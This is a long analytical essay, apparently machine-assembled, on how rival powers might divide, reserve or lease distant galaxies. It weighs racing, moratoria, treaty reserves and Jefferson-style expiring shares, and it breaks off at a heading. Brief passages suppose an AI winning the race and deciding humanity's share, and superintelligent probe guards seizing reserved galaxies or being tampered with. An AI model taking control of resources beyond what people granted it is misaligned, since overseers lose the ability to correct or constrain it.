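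One commenter accepted that a one-year gap would be decisive but thought it wouldn't happen, because no faction with the technology would wait a year to start growing while its rivals doubled. On this view, the factions would race hard but none would get ahead. Another commenter suspected that Earth had so much room for growth that somebody would win there first, and the solar-system stage would then add little.

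The advantage of a one-year lead depends on how fast the machines can multiply. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that the collectors' area doubles about every seven months on average, so a leader one year ahead would have a little over three times its rival's area. If the machines doubled every month, as the first commenter thought possible, the leader would have 4,096 times as much. If doubling took five years, the leader would have only 15% more.

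A sceptic thought the scenario depended on technology that barely exists, and compared today's engineers to a medieval blacksmith who wants to build a gigafactory. Closing that gap quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, and nobody could hide one. Secrecy matters because rivals who can see a lead may try to match it or stop it. The model's author gave only a 20% chance that somebody could disguise the project as ordinary asteroid mining, and then not for long. He also admitted that his estimate of 20 to 60 years for building a swarm rested on his own unpublished calculations.

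For distant galaxies, a short head start gives almost no advantage by itself. A probe that leaves a year late for a galaxy a billion light-years away can still arrive first by using less than a millionth more energy. The earlier example of A and B assumed that whoever launched alone would certainly get the galaxy. That assumption holds for the nearest stars, where a year is a large part of the trip, but it holds for distant galaxies only if the leader uses its head start to prevent anyone else from launching.

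So the incentive to race is probably weaker at launch than that example suggests, and stronger in the years before. An early division reduces this incentive only if the parties sign before the struggle on Earth and in the solar system begins, and believe the treaty will still hold when the struggle is over.

### The lock-in of the winner

An open race can also freeze present values, which is what critics of early division fear. A power that won everything could use loyal AIs and obedient successors to keep its values in force, just as the owner of a treaty share could, but without needing anyone else's agreement.

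Later arrivals would probably struggle to undo the result. One guess, offered with the three-stage model, is that a star system with a full swarm could defend itself with a fifth of the energy that an equal attacker spends, and perhaps with a twentieth. Defenders can scatter debris to absorb the first blows and then repair the damage, while an attacker a hundred light-years away has to wait a century to learn whether the strike worked. Attackers would probably have the advantage in the first years after landing, before the settlers have built much. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, the outcome stays open for only a few decades at each star.

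A race could also have more than one winner. If nobody could keep the others from launching, several powers might each seize some of the galaxies. The galaxies would still be divided, but the shares would depend on speed instead of negotiation. The owners could still trade with one another, but there would be no ban on slavery or torture and no guard on the probes to enforce one.

Forethought thinks this lack of rules could be disastrous. Among billions of galaxies, some settlers will probably create enormous suffering or, if physics allows it, set off a reaction that destroys everything it reaches at the speed of light. If each star system had a one in a million chance of doing so, and people settled a billion systems, it would almost certainly happen somewhere. But a treaty that gave out galaxies and let their owners do whatever they liked would have the same problem. These risks therefore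 favor a division over a race only if the division includes common rules and a way to enforce them.

### Whether a division ends the race or moves it

A treaty can also set off a race. If shares follow bargaining power, every party has a reason to become as strong as possible before it signs. According to the critic who wants to ban the sale of galaxies, the space governance supplement to *AI 2040* describes this danger, but the scenario's own epilogue creates it by turning the wealth people hold before AGI into galaxies. People who expect to keep forever whatever they hold when shares are fixed will take reckless bets and fight any safety measure that might delay their gains.

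In a standard economic model of contests, two parties compete for a prize worth 100, and each receives a share equal to its share of their combined spending on strength. Each does best by spending 25, whatever agreement it would have preferred. They split the prize equally, so each ends up with a net 25, less than the 30 that A and B each expected from racing. Ten equal parties together spend 90 to divide the 100. These figures assume that the parties can spend something as valuable to them as the galaxies. No army would use up that much value, but a serious risk of war or of losing control of AI might.

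Negotiators could remove the incentive by basing shares on something nobody can change any more, such as each country's population in a past year. People would find new ways to compete over any measure they could still influence. If shares depended on the number of people alive at signing, the number of claimants might grow. A commenter on the critic's essay worried that people would clone themselves to claim more, and the critic suggested counting all of a person's clones as one claimant. If altruists received a tenth of the galaxies, people would learn to look altruistic. But the strongest parties may refuse to sign an agreement based on past population, because it has nothing to do with who would win a race.

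*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects to the use of bargaining power in another part of the plan, the rules for AI development. Under those rules, countries would forbid a method of training AI if most of them, weighted by bargaining power, agreed that it was unsafe. The essay argues that contracts and constitutions normally limit what the strong can get by bargaining, and that countries would hesitate to sign an agreement that only helps them use force with better information. If a galactic treaty used the same weights to settle disputes, countries would keep competing for strength after they signed it.

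MacAskill is more hopeful that rivals would prefer to share. He argues that, with so much to share, a party should much prefer a guaranteed 80% to an 80% chance of winning everything. This is true for claimants with diminishing returns. With linear returns, the two are worth the same, and a party would need another reason to agree to a division, which could be the damage that racing does. If the race had a one in five chance of destroying everything, the 80% chance of winning would fall to 64%.

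### A simple comparison

An illustrative formula can put these costs together. Let *a* be the value of a full division by present values, and *w* the value of what a race winner would do with everything, after the resources burned on the way. Both are fractions of the best future possible. Let *d* be the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. Division is better when

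*a* > (1 − *d*)*w*.

| Illustration | Division | Race |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.2, *w* = 0.1, *d* = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| *a* = 0.2, *w* = 0.3, *d* = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| *a* = 0.2, *w* = 0.3, *d* = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

If *a* and *d* are both 0.2, the race is better than division only if the winner's choices are worth more than 0.25. The formula therefore supports division unless there is a positive reason to think the winner would choose better than the claimants.

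But it assumes that reaching a division is safe. If the competition for bargaining power has its own chance of catastrophe, *c*, the left side becomes (1 − *c*)*a*. When *c* equals *d*, the two risks cancel, and only the comparison between *a* and *w* remains. An early division therefore has a safety advantage only if that competition is less dangerous than the race it replaces.

*d* is also smaller than it first appears, because it should include only the danger that dividing the galaxies would remove. The United States and China have plenty of reasons to race for superintelligence that have nothing to do with other galaxies. In *AI 2040*, they stop that race with an agreement about AI, so most of the danger has passed before they turn to space. If a separate treaty has already cut the chance of catastrophe to 2%, the comparison depends almost entirely on *a* and *w*.

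A treaty might also collapse, as *On Owning Galaxies* gives reason to expect, but this need not change which option is better. If the division holds with probability *h*, and the parties otherwise race as they would have done anyway, the division is worth *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)*w*. This exceeds the value of the race whenever *a* exceeds (1 − *d*)*w*. With the figures in the table's first row and an even chance of collapse, signing is worth 0.14 and racing 0.08. A weak treaty still brings a gain, though a smaller one, unless it takes so much effort that people neglect AI safety, or its collapse leaves the honest parties vulnerable to somebody who prepared to cheat.

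### When one winner might choose better

If the winner were a person picked at random, there would be little reason to expect *w* to exceed *a*. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the right moral view. A random winner then has a 0.1% chance of using everything well, while in a broad division the people with that view own 0.1% of the galaxies. If each galaxy counts equally, the two have the same expected value. A division can then be improved by trade between owners, which isn't possible when one person owns everything.

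The same arithmetic applies to terrible outcomes. If an open race has a 1% chance of producing a winner who would torture whole populations, an early division would almost certainly give about 1% of the galaxies to such an owner. The expected amount of torture is the same in both cases, although a division's common rules could prevent it.

A winner might still choose better because, without rivals, it has time to reflect. In the illustration with two moral views, choosing now was worth 0.55, reflecting first was worth 0.82, and a division in which half the owners reflected was worth 0.685. A winner who was certain to reflect would therefore do better than that division if the race were safe. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, the winner's 0.82 falls to about 0.66, slightly less than the division is worth. The two are equal when the chance of catastrophe is about 16%. But if there is only a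 30% chance that the winner will reflect, the race is worth 0.63 even with no risk of catastrophe.

Winners are not random, though, because a race favours parties that take risks and distrust their rivals. A party that has just beaten everybody may also feel no need to reconsider. The paper that presents the three-stage model accepts that a party in control of the solar system could design a galactic civilisation carefully from the beginning, but predicts that it would probably still do something awful.

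However, a broad treaty might have to include dictators, while the winner of a race might be an alliance of democracies. Threats between neighbours could also cancel much of a division's value, and a single owner would not face them. The chance that the leading party is decent varies from case to case, and people who are ahead tend to overestimate it.

The winner might also be an AI. MacAskill argues that training AIs to have good values, as well as to accept human control, could improve even futures in which humans lose control. An AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and fill the rest of the universe with something worthwhile, if strange. Such work raises *w* without making the race more dangerous, and a very good AI could in principle use the galaxies better than eight billion owners acting on their present opinions.

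Among worlds with one leader, MacAskill prefers those in which many people share power, such as a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a single country with power spread among several companies and strong protections against a takeover. A leader like this would be less likely to impose one person's values on everything. Its members would also have to settle who decides what happens to each galaxy, and they would have the same reasons as rival states to divide the galaxies early or to wait.

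## Leaving part of the universe unallocated

The parties could give out some of the galaxies now, which would weaken the race incentive, and hold back the rest until people have had more time to think about how to use them. The part they hold back, called the reserve share, can be anything from zero (a full division) to 100%, which amounts to a moratorium, an agreement that nobody launches or claims for a time.

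### Release by date or by distance

According to the critic who wants to ban the sale of galaxies, the space governance supplement to *AI 2040* suggests releasing all resources in equal rounds, with a tenth at once, another tenth after a hundred years, the next after a thousand, and so on. If each later round came ten times as late as the one before, people would have given out 60% of the galaxies after a million years, and on Ord's figures the expansion of space would have put only 0.02% out of reach. By the ninth round, after a billion years, about a fifth would be out of reach. Waiting between the early rounds would therefore lose almost nothing, but the last few rounds would have to come sooner than this pattern suggests.

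The critic would instead release stars by distance. People would allot everything within 1,000 light-years of the Sun now, and each further shell, also 1,000 light-years thick, through some later competition or civic process. This is very close to a moratorium, because the first sphere lies well inside the Milky Way and contains roughly 10 million stars, or one for every 800 people alive. At least 10²¹ stars would stay in the reserve.

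There would also be about 16 million shells to release. If one were released each century, the boundary of the allotted region would move outward by ten light-years a year while the edge of the reachable universe moved inward by one. The two would meet after about 1.5 billion years, when roughly a quarter of the galaxies would be out of reach. The outermost fifth of the distance contains half of all reachable galaxies, so shells of equal thickness would leave most of the universe to the latest rounds.

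The two schedules also differ in where the reserve lies. Under the critic's schedule, early owners get the stars they could visit or hear from, and the reserve begins beyond those stars. Under a release by date, reserved galaxies could lie next to settled ones, where neighbours could more easily poach them but also watch them.

Galaxies can be left unallocated without delaying the probes sent to them. At 99% of light speed, a probe reaches a galaxy a billion light-years away 10 million years later than a radio signal sent at the same time. People could launch unowned probes at once, argue over the allocation for most of those 10 million years, and then radio instructions to each probe. They would lose almost no galaxies to the expansion of space, but everyone would have to trust the probes' builders not to send their own instructions first.

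### Holding galaxies in trust

The parties could also appoint trustees to look after some of the galaxies for people not yet born. The Moon Agreement of 1979 is the nearest thing to a legal model. It calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", forbids anyone to own the Moon or any resources not yet extracted from it, and requires due regard for the interests of future generations.

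Reason's *Why You Can't Settle Mars or Colonize the Moon Without Real Property Rights* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, illustrates the usual objection with a hypothetical company that brings platinum home from an asteroid. Countries that signed the agreement sue for a share of the profits, and if they win, nobody invests in asteroid mining again. They would probably lose, according to the article, because only 18 countries have ratified the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The objection matters less for other galaxies, since nobody is investing in them yet and most of them could never send anything home.

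The American Congress set aside part of a much smaller frontier when it planned the sale of land northwest of the Ohio River, though the Native nations who lived there had no say in the plan. Under the Land Ordinance of 1785, surveyors divided the land into townships of 36 lots of one square mile each. Congress kept lot 16 of every township to support the local public schools, and four more lots for the United States to sell later, so the first sales left out about 14% of each township.

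Lot 16 lay near the middle of the township, so Congress could not leave the schools only land nobody else wanted. The buyers also had a reason to protect the lot, because their own children would go to the school. A cosmic treaty could similarly reserve a fixed share of the galaxies in every region.

The trustees did less well than the surveyors. Ohio's officials leased many school lots on poor terms, squatters occupied others, and in 1826 Congress let the state sell them. In 1910 Congress put much stricter conditions on the school land it gave Arizona and New Mexico, and western states still hold tens of millions of acres in trust. Better rules can help, but Congress learned which ones it needed by watching officials waste the first lots.

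Notes from a talk on property in space, published by the Foresight Institute, cite Alaska as a place where sharing income from public resources works, but warn that corruption could break such a scheme elsewhere. Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in a fund that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not its earnings, and in 2016 the governor, facing a budget gap, vetoed about half of that year's dividend. Trustees of galaxies would face similar pressure over anything their founding document did not protect.

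Human trustees could not watch over galaxies for millions of years, so the superintelligent guards that Forethought wants on every probe would probably do it instead. A guard that can stop settlers from taking reserved galaxies could also take those galaxies itself, or hand them to whoever had tampered with it. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

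Forethought also notes that guards of different designs would not all share the same flaw, but that using more designs makes it more likely that at least one has a flaw. One failure anywhere is fatal if the guards must stop someone from destroying the universe, but variety looks better if they only protect a reserve. Suppose every design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance of losing the entire reserve. With a hundred designs that each guard a hundredth of it, there is a 63% chance of losing something, but the loss would almost always be at most a few percent. This advantage holds only if thieves can't use one stolen part to seize the others.

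### How large a reserve rivals would accept

Rivals will not leave galaxies in a reserve if they would do better by breaking the agreement and trying to take everything. Let *s* be a party's share, *q* its chance of winning if it breaks out first, and *d* the chance that the resulting race destroys everything. If *v*(*s*) is the value the party puts on its share and *v*(1) the value it puts on the whole reachable universe, it will stay in the agreement if

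*v*(*s*) ≥ (1 − *d*) *q* *v*(1).

Suppose two rivals each have a 60% chance of winning if they move first, and the race has a 20% chance of destroying everything. Moving first is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the value of all the galaxies. With linear returns, each rival needs 48% of the galaxies to have no reason to move first. Together they need 96%, which leaves 4% for a reserve.

Diminishing returns allow a much larger reserve. If value grows as the square root of holdings, a quarter of the galaxies is worth half as much as all of them. A party then needs only 0.48², or about 23%, of the galaxies to be as well off as it would expect to be after breaking out. Giving two such rivals this share leaves about 54% for a reserve.

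The figures are illustrations, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Illustration | Each needs, linear | Reserve, linear | Each needs, square root | Reserve, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.6, *d* = 0.2 | 48% | 4% | 23% | 54% |
| *q* = 0.5, *d* = 0.2 | 40% | 20% | 16% | 68% |
| *q* = 0.6, *d* = 0.5 | 30% | 40% | 9% | 82% |
| *q* = 0.7, *d* = 0.2 | 56% | no agreement | 31% | 37% |

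In the last row, two linear rivals would need 112% of the galaxies between them, so no division could satisfy both, with or without a reserve. Whether a division satisfies the parties depends on what they believe about *q* and *d*. Two overconfident rivals may each put their chance at 70% when it is really 50%, and a general who doesn't believe in AI catastrophe will set *d* near zero.

More rivals allow a larger reserve only if returns diminish. If ten parties each have a 12% chance of winning and *d* is still 20%, each needs 9.6% under linear returns, and the reserve is still 4%. Under square-root returns, each needs less than 1%, and the reserve is 91%.

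If one of two rivals has linear returns and the other has square-root returns, they need 48% and 23%, which leaves 29% unallocated. If both had square-root returns, 54% would be left. Critics of early division often most fear claimants with linear returns, such as a movement that wants its temples on every planet or a ruler who wants as many subjects as possible. These claimants also leave the smallest reserve for later reconsideration. Altruists who want to fill the universe with happy people have linear returns too, so to get a larger reserve they would have to accept a smaller share than they could get by threatening to race.

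No party can see its rivals' returns directly. Since a party that appears insatiable can demand 48% and one that appears modest only 23%, every party has a reason to act insatiable. Negotiators may therefore settle on the 4% reserve even if most parties would have been content with much smaller shares.

The calculation so far assumes that the parties expect nothing from the reserve. If they expect to share it equally later, they can accept a much bigger one. Suppose two linear rivals split the allotted part equally, and each believes it will get its half of the reserve with probability *t* and nothing otherwise. If breakout is worth 48%, the largest reserve they would accept is 0.04/(1 − *t*), which is 8% if *t* is one half and 40% if *t* is 90%. They would accept a moratorium only if both were at least 96% sure of getting their half. Rivals with square-root returns would need to be only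 about 68% sure.

Trust can therefore make modest appetites much less necessary. But parties can be that sure of an equal half only if the treaty more or less promises it to them. Such a promise settles who will get the reserve and leaves open only when they will get it and what it will be used for.

### What a reserve is worth

In the earlier comparison, a full division by present values was worth 0.2 of the best possible future and an open race 0.08. If galaxies that people allot after reflection are worth 0.5, a division with the 4% reserve is worth 0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.5, or about 0.21. With the 54% reserve, it is worth about 0.36.

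A moratorium that holds until people have finished reflecting is worth 0.5, and one that collapses into the race is worth 0.08. A moratorium therefore beats the division with the small reserve if it has more than about a 31% chance of holding, and the division with the large reserve if it has more than about a 67% chance. These thresholds assume that the division is certain to hold. If the division might collapse into the same race, the moratorium needs to be more than about 31% as likely to hold as the division with the small reserve, or 67% as likely as the division with the large reserve.

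Square-root rivals can agree on a large reserve, so they need a moratorium less. Linear rivals can reserve almost nothing, so a moratorium would help them more, but they must be 96% sure of their later share before they will agree to one.

These numbers assume that reflection improves what people do. If there were only a 30% chance that claimants would act on what they had learned, the reserved galaxies would be worth 0.29 instead of 0.5. The value of the division with the large reserve would fall from 0.36 to about 0.25. A moratorium would need an 80% chance of holding to beat that division, and a 59% chance to beat the one with the small reserve.

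Reflection could also fail if values had already been locked in on Earth. If a government spent the waiting period building obedient successors, the reserve would go to people whose values were as fixed as those of any early owner. Leaving galaxies unallocated does not by itself keep the people who will later decide about them open to persuasion.

### Whether a moratorium would last

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes several ways to delay settlement. Countries could ban the ownership of certain space resources, require multilateral approval before anyone claims them, or establish a norm. A restriction might take effect only when some condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. He also suggests that new space laws include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or claims to anything there, conditional on international agreement. He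 thinks an advocate could get such a clause accepted without much pushback, presumably because few legislators expect anyone to make the trip soon.

80,000 Hours is more doubtful about delay. It argues that serious delays in space may need more multilateral agreement than anyone can get, because companies want profits and governments worry about reconnaissance, security and rivals who might dominate space. It suggests working out in advance how to allocate property instead. This may be right for mining in the solar system, where commercial and military interests are already involved. The argument is weaker for distant galaxies, which nobody can profit from yet, although the equipment for reaching them would come from industry in the solar system.

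Recent American politics gives some support to both sides. In November 2026, President Trump proclaimed that Americans have the right to develop and settle the solar system under United States law. Josh Dinner (2026) reports in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* that the proclamation provides no new funding or programmes and gives no orders to federal agencies. It also concerns the solar system, so a moratorium on launches to other stars would not contradict it. But it claims that the leading nation in space "will shape the future of humanity", which comes close to stating the incentive to race.

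The Outer Space Treaty forbids national claims, so in a sense a moratorium already exists, but any party can leave the treaty with a year's notice. *Trump's space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go* (Blaze Media, 2026) argues that the United States should leave because the riches of space will go to nations able to pursue and defend their interests there.

Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten about how long an agreement to slow AI could last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let the last one lapse in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. He concludes that governments should finish whatever they want to do under such an agreement within a decade or two. He adds that the technology gets cheaper every year, so more people become able to cheat. More parties would also become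 able to break an agreement on launches, since a party with a thousandth of the finished swarm of solar collectors could send probes to every reachable galaxy within a year.

Suppose a moratorium has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. The chance that it still holds stays above 67% for about 40 years and above 31% for about 115 years. The moratorium would be the better choice only if reflection produced its results within those times. That might be enough time to settle whether digital minds can suffer, but it is far short of the thousands of years Ord hopes for.

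The most encouraging precedent is the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, during the Cold War. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The treaty settled none of these disputes. Under Article IV, countries keep their existing claims when they join, but while the treaty is in force nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does can strengthen or weaken a claim. A country gains no title by building a base first, so it has much less reason to hurry. The treaty also lets the countries inspect one another's stations. Britain and Argentina stayed in it even while fighting over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

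The delay also gave governments time to change their minds. In 1988 the treaty's members agreed on a convention to regulate mining in Antarctica. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the members signed a protocol that banned mining. From 2048, any country with full voting rights can ask for a conference to review the ban. If the signatories of 1959 had divided the continent among themselves, each could have started mining its share.

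But Antarctica is an easier case than the galaxies, because its minerals lie under ice and nobody could use them to dominate the world. A legal rule that occupation creates no title also does little if the occupier can keep everyone else out for a billion years. A cosmic version of Article IV would need someone to remove probes that launched early or stop them from settling. Because launches take so little time once the collectors are ready, inspectors would have to watch for the construction of collectors and launchers long before the first probe launches.

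A moratorium on launches alone could make the eventual race worse. One reader of *AI 2040* argued that if an AI pause broke down after companies had kept building better chips, progress would be much faster than before. Similarly, if rivals are allowed to build swarms during a moratorium, each could launch everything within hours of its end. A moratorium that also limits collectors avoids this, but people would have to give up energy they want for other things.

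The moratorium might become easier to keep after governments have built AIs they can trust. In *AI 2040*, governments give such AIs final control of their nuclear weapons around 2040. Alexander thinks going slowly then becomes so much less dangerous that the AIs could take until 2100 to get superintelligence right. AIs given similar control of spacecraft launchers could refuse to use them early.

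The parties would still need to decide how the moratorium ends. If ending it requires everyone's consent, one government that wants the stars left alone forever can keep it in place. If it expires on a set date before a division is agreed, the race begins then, so a party that expects to win will stall the talks until that day. Naming a fallback, such as equal shares per country, removes the strongest party's incentive to stall but gives a smaller one to the countries that most prefer the fallback.

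### Competing for the reserve

The critic of *AI 2040* sees an advantage in having many rounds, because people can fix the mistakes of one round before the next. But the first round gives some claimants more power over the second. The critic admits that if people can use the resources they already hold to enhance themselves, later rounds would need an adjustment to stay fair. One commenter thought that inequality past a certain point keeps growing, because those who have more use it to get laws changed in their favour or to take what others have.

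How fast this happens depends on how much the rules reward strength. Suppose the galaxies are released in ten equal rounds, and A gets 60% of the first round and B gets 40%. If they split each later round in proportion to what they already own, A still has 60% at the end. If they split it in proportion to the squares of their holdings, so that a party twice as big gets four times as much, A ends up with 84%. Under this second rule, staged release has much the same result as a race, but the early leader gets the galaxies more slowly.

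Competition for the reserve can also use up its value. In the standard contest described earlier, two equal rivals together spend half of what a prize is worth to them. If a fight over the 54% reserve wasted half of its value, the whole division would be worth about 0.23, hardly more than the 0.2 of a division with no reserve. The rivals would probably not spend that much, but they could lose most of the benefit of waiting without fighting very hard.

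Claimants could also sell their shares of the reserve before anyone releases it. If such contracts are legal, a billionaire could pay people now for whatever they may receive in a century, as speculators buy claims in a lawsuit. The parties could refuse to recognise these contracts. This is easier than banning the sale of galaxies that people already own, because a buyer who pays for an unenforceable promise takes the risk himself.

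The most obvious way for a group to win a larger share of a later round is to add people who will have a claim to it. Suppose the second round, after a century, gives everyone alive an equal share. A movement that starts with 1% of eight billion people and doubles every 25 years, while the rest of the population stays constant, will have about 14% of the population by then. If its members are software minds that double their number every year by copying themselves, it will have 91% within ten years.

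Something like this has happened in Antarctica on a tiny scale. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where she gave birth in January 1978, and Chile later arranged births at a base of its own. Under Article IV these births could not strengthen either country's claim, but both governments apparently wanted them on record in case the treaty ever ended.

The critic's rule that a person and all their clones count as one claimant works for exact copies, but it is much harder to apply to a thousand minds with different memories and personalities that all want the same temples built. The critic would treat forcing one's values on offspring as a violation of their rights, but parents have always tried to pass on their values, so a court would have to distinguish upbringing from programming.

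The Foresight Institute's notes recommend an instantaneous headcount for the first payment of a resource dividend, because otherwise people would have children or move house to collect more. For galaxies, this would mean counting everyone alive on the day of signing and giving each person's descendants the same total share in every later round, so that a family would gain nothing by having more children. People may still object to this. Alaska first planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived in the state longer, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court struck down the plan as unfair to newer residents.

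A headcount on the day of signing also leaves out everyone who comes into existence later without a listed ancestor, which could include nearly all digital minds. If reflection showed that they deserved galaxies, the reserve would be the natural source, but the headcount would already have promised it to someone else. Leaving the rule for later rounds open lets the parties learn who should have a claim, while fixing it now stops people from gaming it. As a possible compromise, the treaty could say only that holdings from earlier rounds and copies made after signing give no advantage, and leave everything else to the people who hold the next round.

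## Allotments that expire or can be revised

Later rounds of allocation can correct mistakes only in galaxies that nobody owns yet. Correcting shares that people already hold requires allotments that expire, need renewal or can be changed by an agreed procedure. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison disagreed about such arrangements in the eighteenth century, and most of their arguments also apply to galaxies.

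In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it and live off its produce while alive but may not restrict its use after they die. He argued that if a man could commit his land for ever to paying his debts, he could spend the income of several later generations, and the land would then belong to the dead.

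Jefferson used a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon to work out how long a generation's decisions should last. If the number of births is the same every year and people die at the ages in the table, half of the people over 21 at any time will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. By then most of the adults who agreed to a debt, a law or a constitution are dead, so he held that it lapses. He applied the principle to feudal privileges and to land that earlier generations had given to the church for ever. He wrote that even someone who had bought such a privilege honestly had bought something the seller had no right to convey. By this reasoning, nobody alive today could give away a galaxy for more than about 19 years.

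Jefferson did not think a right to repeal old laws was enough. Legislatures represent people unequally, factions capture them and bribery corrupts them, so a bad law can survive even when most people want it gone. A law that expires ends without anyone having to overcome these obstacles.

The number 19 depends on how soon people die. If medicine ended ageing and only accidents killed people, one in 10,000 each year, half the signatories of a treaty would still be alive after about 6,900 years. Critics of early division therefore need another reason for letting shares lapse, which is that people may learn something after they sign.

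In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the idea was a great one but would work badly in practice. Most property rights depend on laws, he argued, so if those laws expired, people who wanted the old distribution back would fight people who wanted a new one. As the expiry date approached, property would lose value, people would have less reason to work steadily, and the shrewd and enterprising would profit at everyone else's expense. Revising a constitution so often would also create factions that might not otherwise exist, and a country that failed to agree on a new constitution could be left without a government.

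Madison saw that the obstacles Jefferson described to repealing a bad law could also block the renewal of a good one. He also thought the living owe something to the dead who improved the land, and that some debts, such as those for repelling an invasion, benefit people not yet born. He preferred to assume that people who don't object to a law accept it. Even so, he hoped Jefferson's principle would serve as a "salutary curb" on any generation tempted to burden its successors. His assumption about consent would be a poor guide in a galaxy whose owner designed all the inhabitants, because the owner could make sure nobody objected.

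Hong Kong's history supports Madison's worry about approaching dates. In 1898 Britain leased the New Territories, which made up most of the colony's land, from China for 99 years. By the late 1970s, lenders were worried that land leases there could not run past 1997, which helped push Britain to raise the matter with China. Property prices fell sharply during the negotiations that followed. In 1997 Britain returned the leased land. It also gave up Hong Kong Island and southern Kowloon, which China had ceded permanently, because they could hardly function without the New Territories.

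### Four ways to keep a share open

| Device | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | The holder has the share until a fixed date, when it returns to a common pool | The holder loses it |
| Renewal clause | The holder keeps the share for another term if a named body approves | The holder loses it |
| Amendment | An agreed majority can change the share's size, holder or rules at any time | The holder keeps it |
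| Condition on use | The share lasts as long as the holder obeys certain rules, and a court or guard can end it for a breach | The holder keeps it |

Large groups often fail to agree, so the last column matters. If a group deadlocks, a share held under a lease or a renewal clause ends, as Jefferson wanted, while a share held under an amendment rule continues, as Madison preferred.

Conditions on an allotment can encourage its owner to hurry or to wait. Under the American Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could get 160 acres free if they lived on the land and farmed it for five years, which encouraged them to settle quickly. A similar condition for galaxies would reward the fastest probes. Critics of early division would want owners to wait, for example by barring them from launching anything until they have spent a minimum time thinking.

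A treaty can combine these devices. Someone might hold a galaxy on a renewable lease, lose it if she tortured anyone there, and live under rules that two-thirds of all owners could amend.

### Temporary agreements

MacAskill, writing for Forethought in 2025, revives Jefferson's idea because he expects AGI to make indefinitely binding agreements possible. He wants every major new law or institution to expire after a set time unless people reauthorise it. The term could be 20 years or last until computers had done a certain amount of computation.

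Measuring an allotment's term by computation rather than calendar time makes sense if digital minds do much of the thinking. If they ran a thousand times as fast as human minds, they would experience a 20-year term as 20,000 years, and a great deal could change in that time. But anyone who expected to gain from an early expiry could bring it closer by running more computers.

MacAskill thinks temporary commitments are most useful where nobody yet has the wisdom to decide well, and he includes the use of space resources among these cases. His example of success is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to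 join. An American company, Comsat, held about 61% of the initial investment, which few other countries would have accepted permanently. The definitive agreements limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the governing board.

A country that expects to grow stronger may accept its share of the galaxies only because the terms will change, while the leading power would rather keep them. A temporary division could therefore attract weaker states but deter the strongest, whose signature matters most for preventing a race.

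Intelsat's members could also renegotiate more easily than the owners of galaxies could. Early satellites wore out within a few years, so the members were not arguing over anything permanent. They still needed one another because a satellite link requires a ground station at each end, whereas the owner of a distant galaxy would need nothing from the other owners once her probe had landed.

### Twenty years, a thousand years, or looser rules only

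The easier a share is to revise, the less secure its holder will feel and the harder everyone will compete to control the revision. Holders feel safe if revision is nearly impossible, but the division then stays as the signatories left it.

Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to ours, is about 2.5 million light-years away. A lease of any ordinary length would end long before a probe arrived, so in practice it gives the holder the right to choose what to launch and when. If she may launch during the lease, and nobody can recall or evict what she sends, even a short lease gives her as much as permanent ownership.

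Suppose someone holds a 20-year lease on a galaxy worth 100. As in the earlier example of A and B, launching in a hurry reduces that value by 20, so she gets 80 if she launches before the lease ends. If she waits and has a chance *p* of renewal, she can expect 100*p*. She will therefore hurry unless she is at least 80% sure of renewal.

An owner who wanted to think for 1,000 years before launching would need 49 renewals. If each were 99% certain, her chance of getting them all would be 61%, and she would do better to launch at once. Waiting would be worthwhile only if each renewal were more than 99.5% certain. Short leases would therefore bring back the incentive to race, even for an owner with no rival for her galaxy.

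Forbidding launches during the lease removes this problem, but it leaves the holder with little more than a place in a queue, much as a moratorium would. The parties would then compete over who decides the renewals. If winning one round gave no advantage in the next, few parties would fight hard for 20 years of control over a galaxy nobody may launch toward. They would fight much harder over the last renewal before launches began. A party that could use one victory to secure the next would fight just as hard from the start.

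The holder of a 1,000-year lease can reflect for centuries and launch shortly before it ends without rushing, losing only about two parts in 10 million of her share to the expansion of space. But nobody can correct her share during those centuries, what she launches will outlast the lease, and she has a thousand years to make her claim permanent by other means. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the essay that proposes inalienable shares, would ban leases this long as indirect sales.

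A rule could also allow later votes to loosen restrictions on owners but never tighten them. Owners might begin under strict limits, including a ban on creating any new kind of mind, and later voters could lift these one at a time. No vote could take anything from an owner, so she would have no reason to launch early out of fear of later votes. Rivals might still campaign to lift the limits they disliked, but they could not win one another's galaxies that way.

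This works only if the first limits are broad enough. For example, if a slavery ban covered only biological humans, no later vote could widen it. But very strict limits make the shares less attractive, so claimants may refuse to sign.

A mistaken vote to loosen a rule would also be permanent. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a majority briefly favours lifting the ban on torture. The ban then has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving five centuries. Requiring two votes a century apart would help, because a brief majority would probably be gone by the second vote.

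### How large a majority

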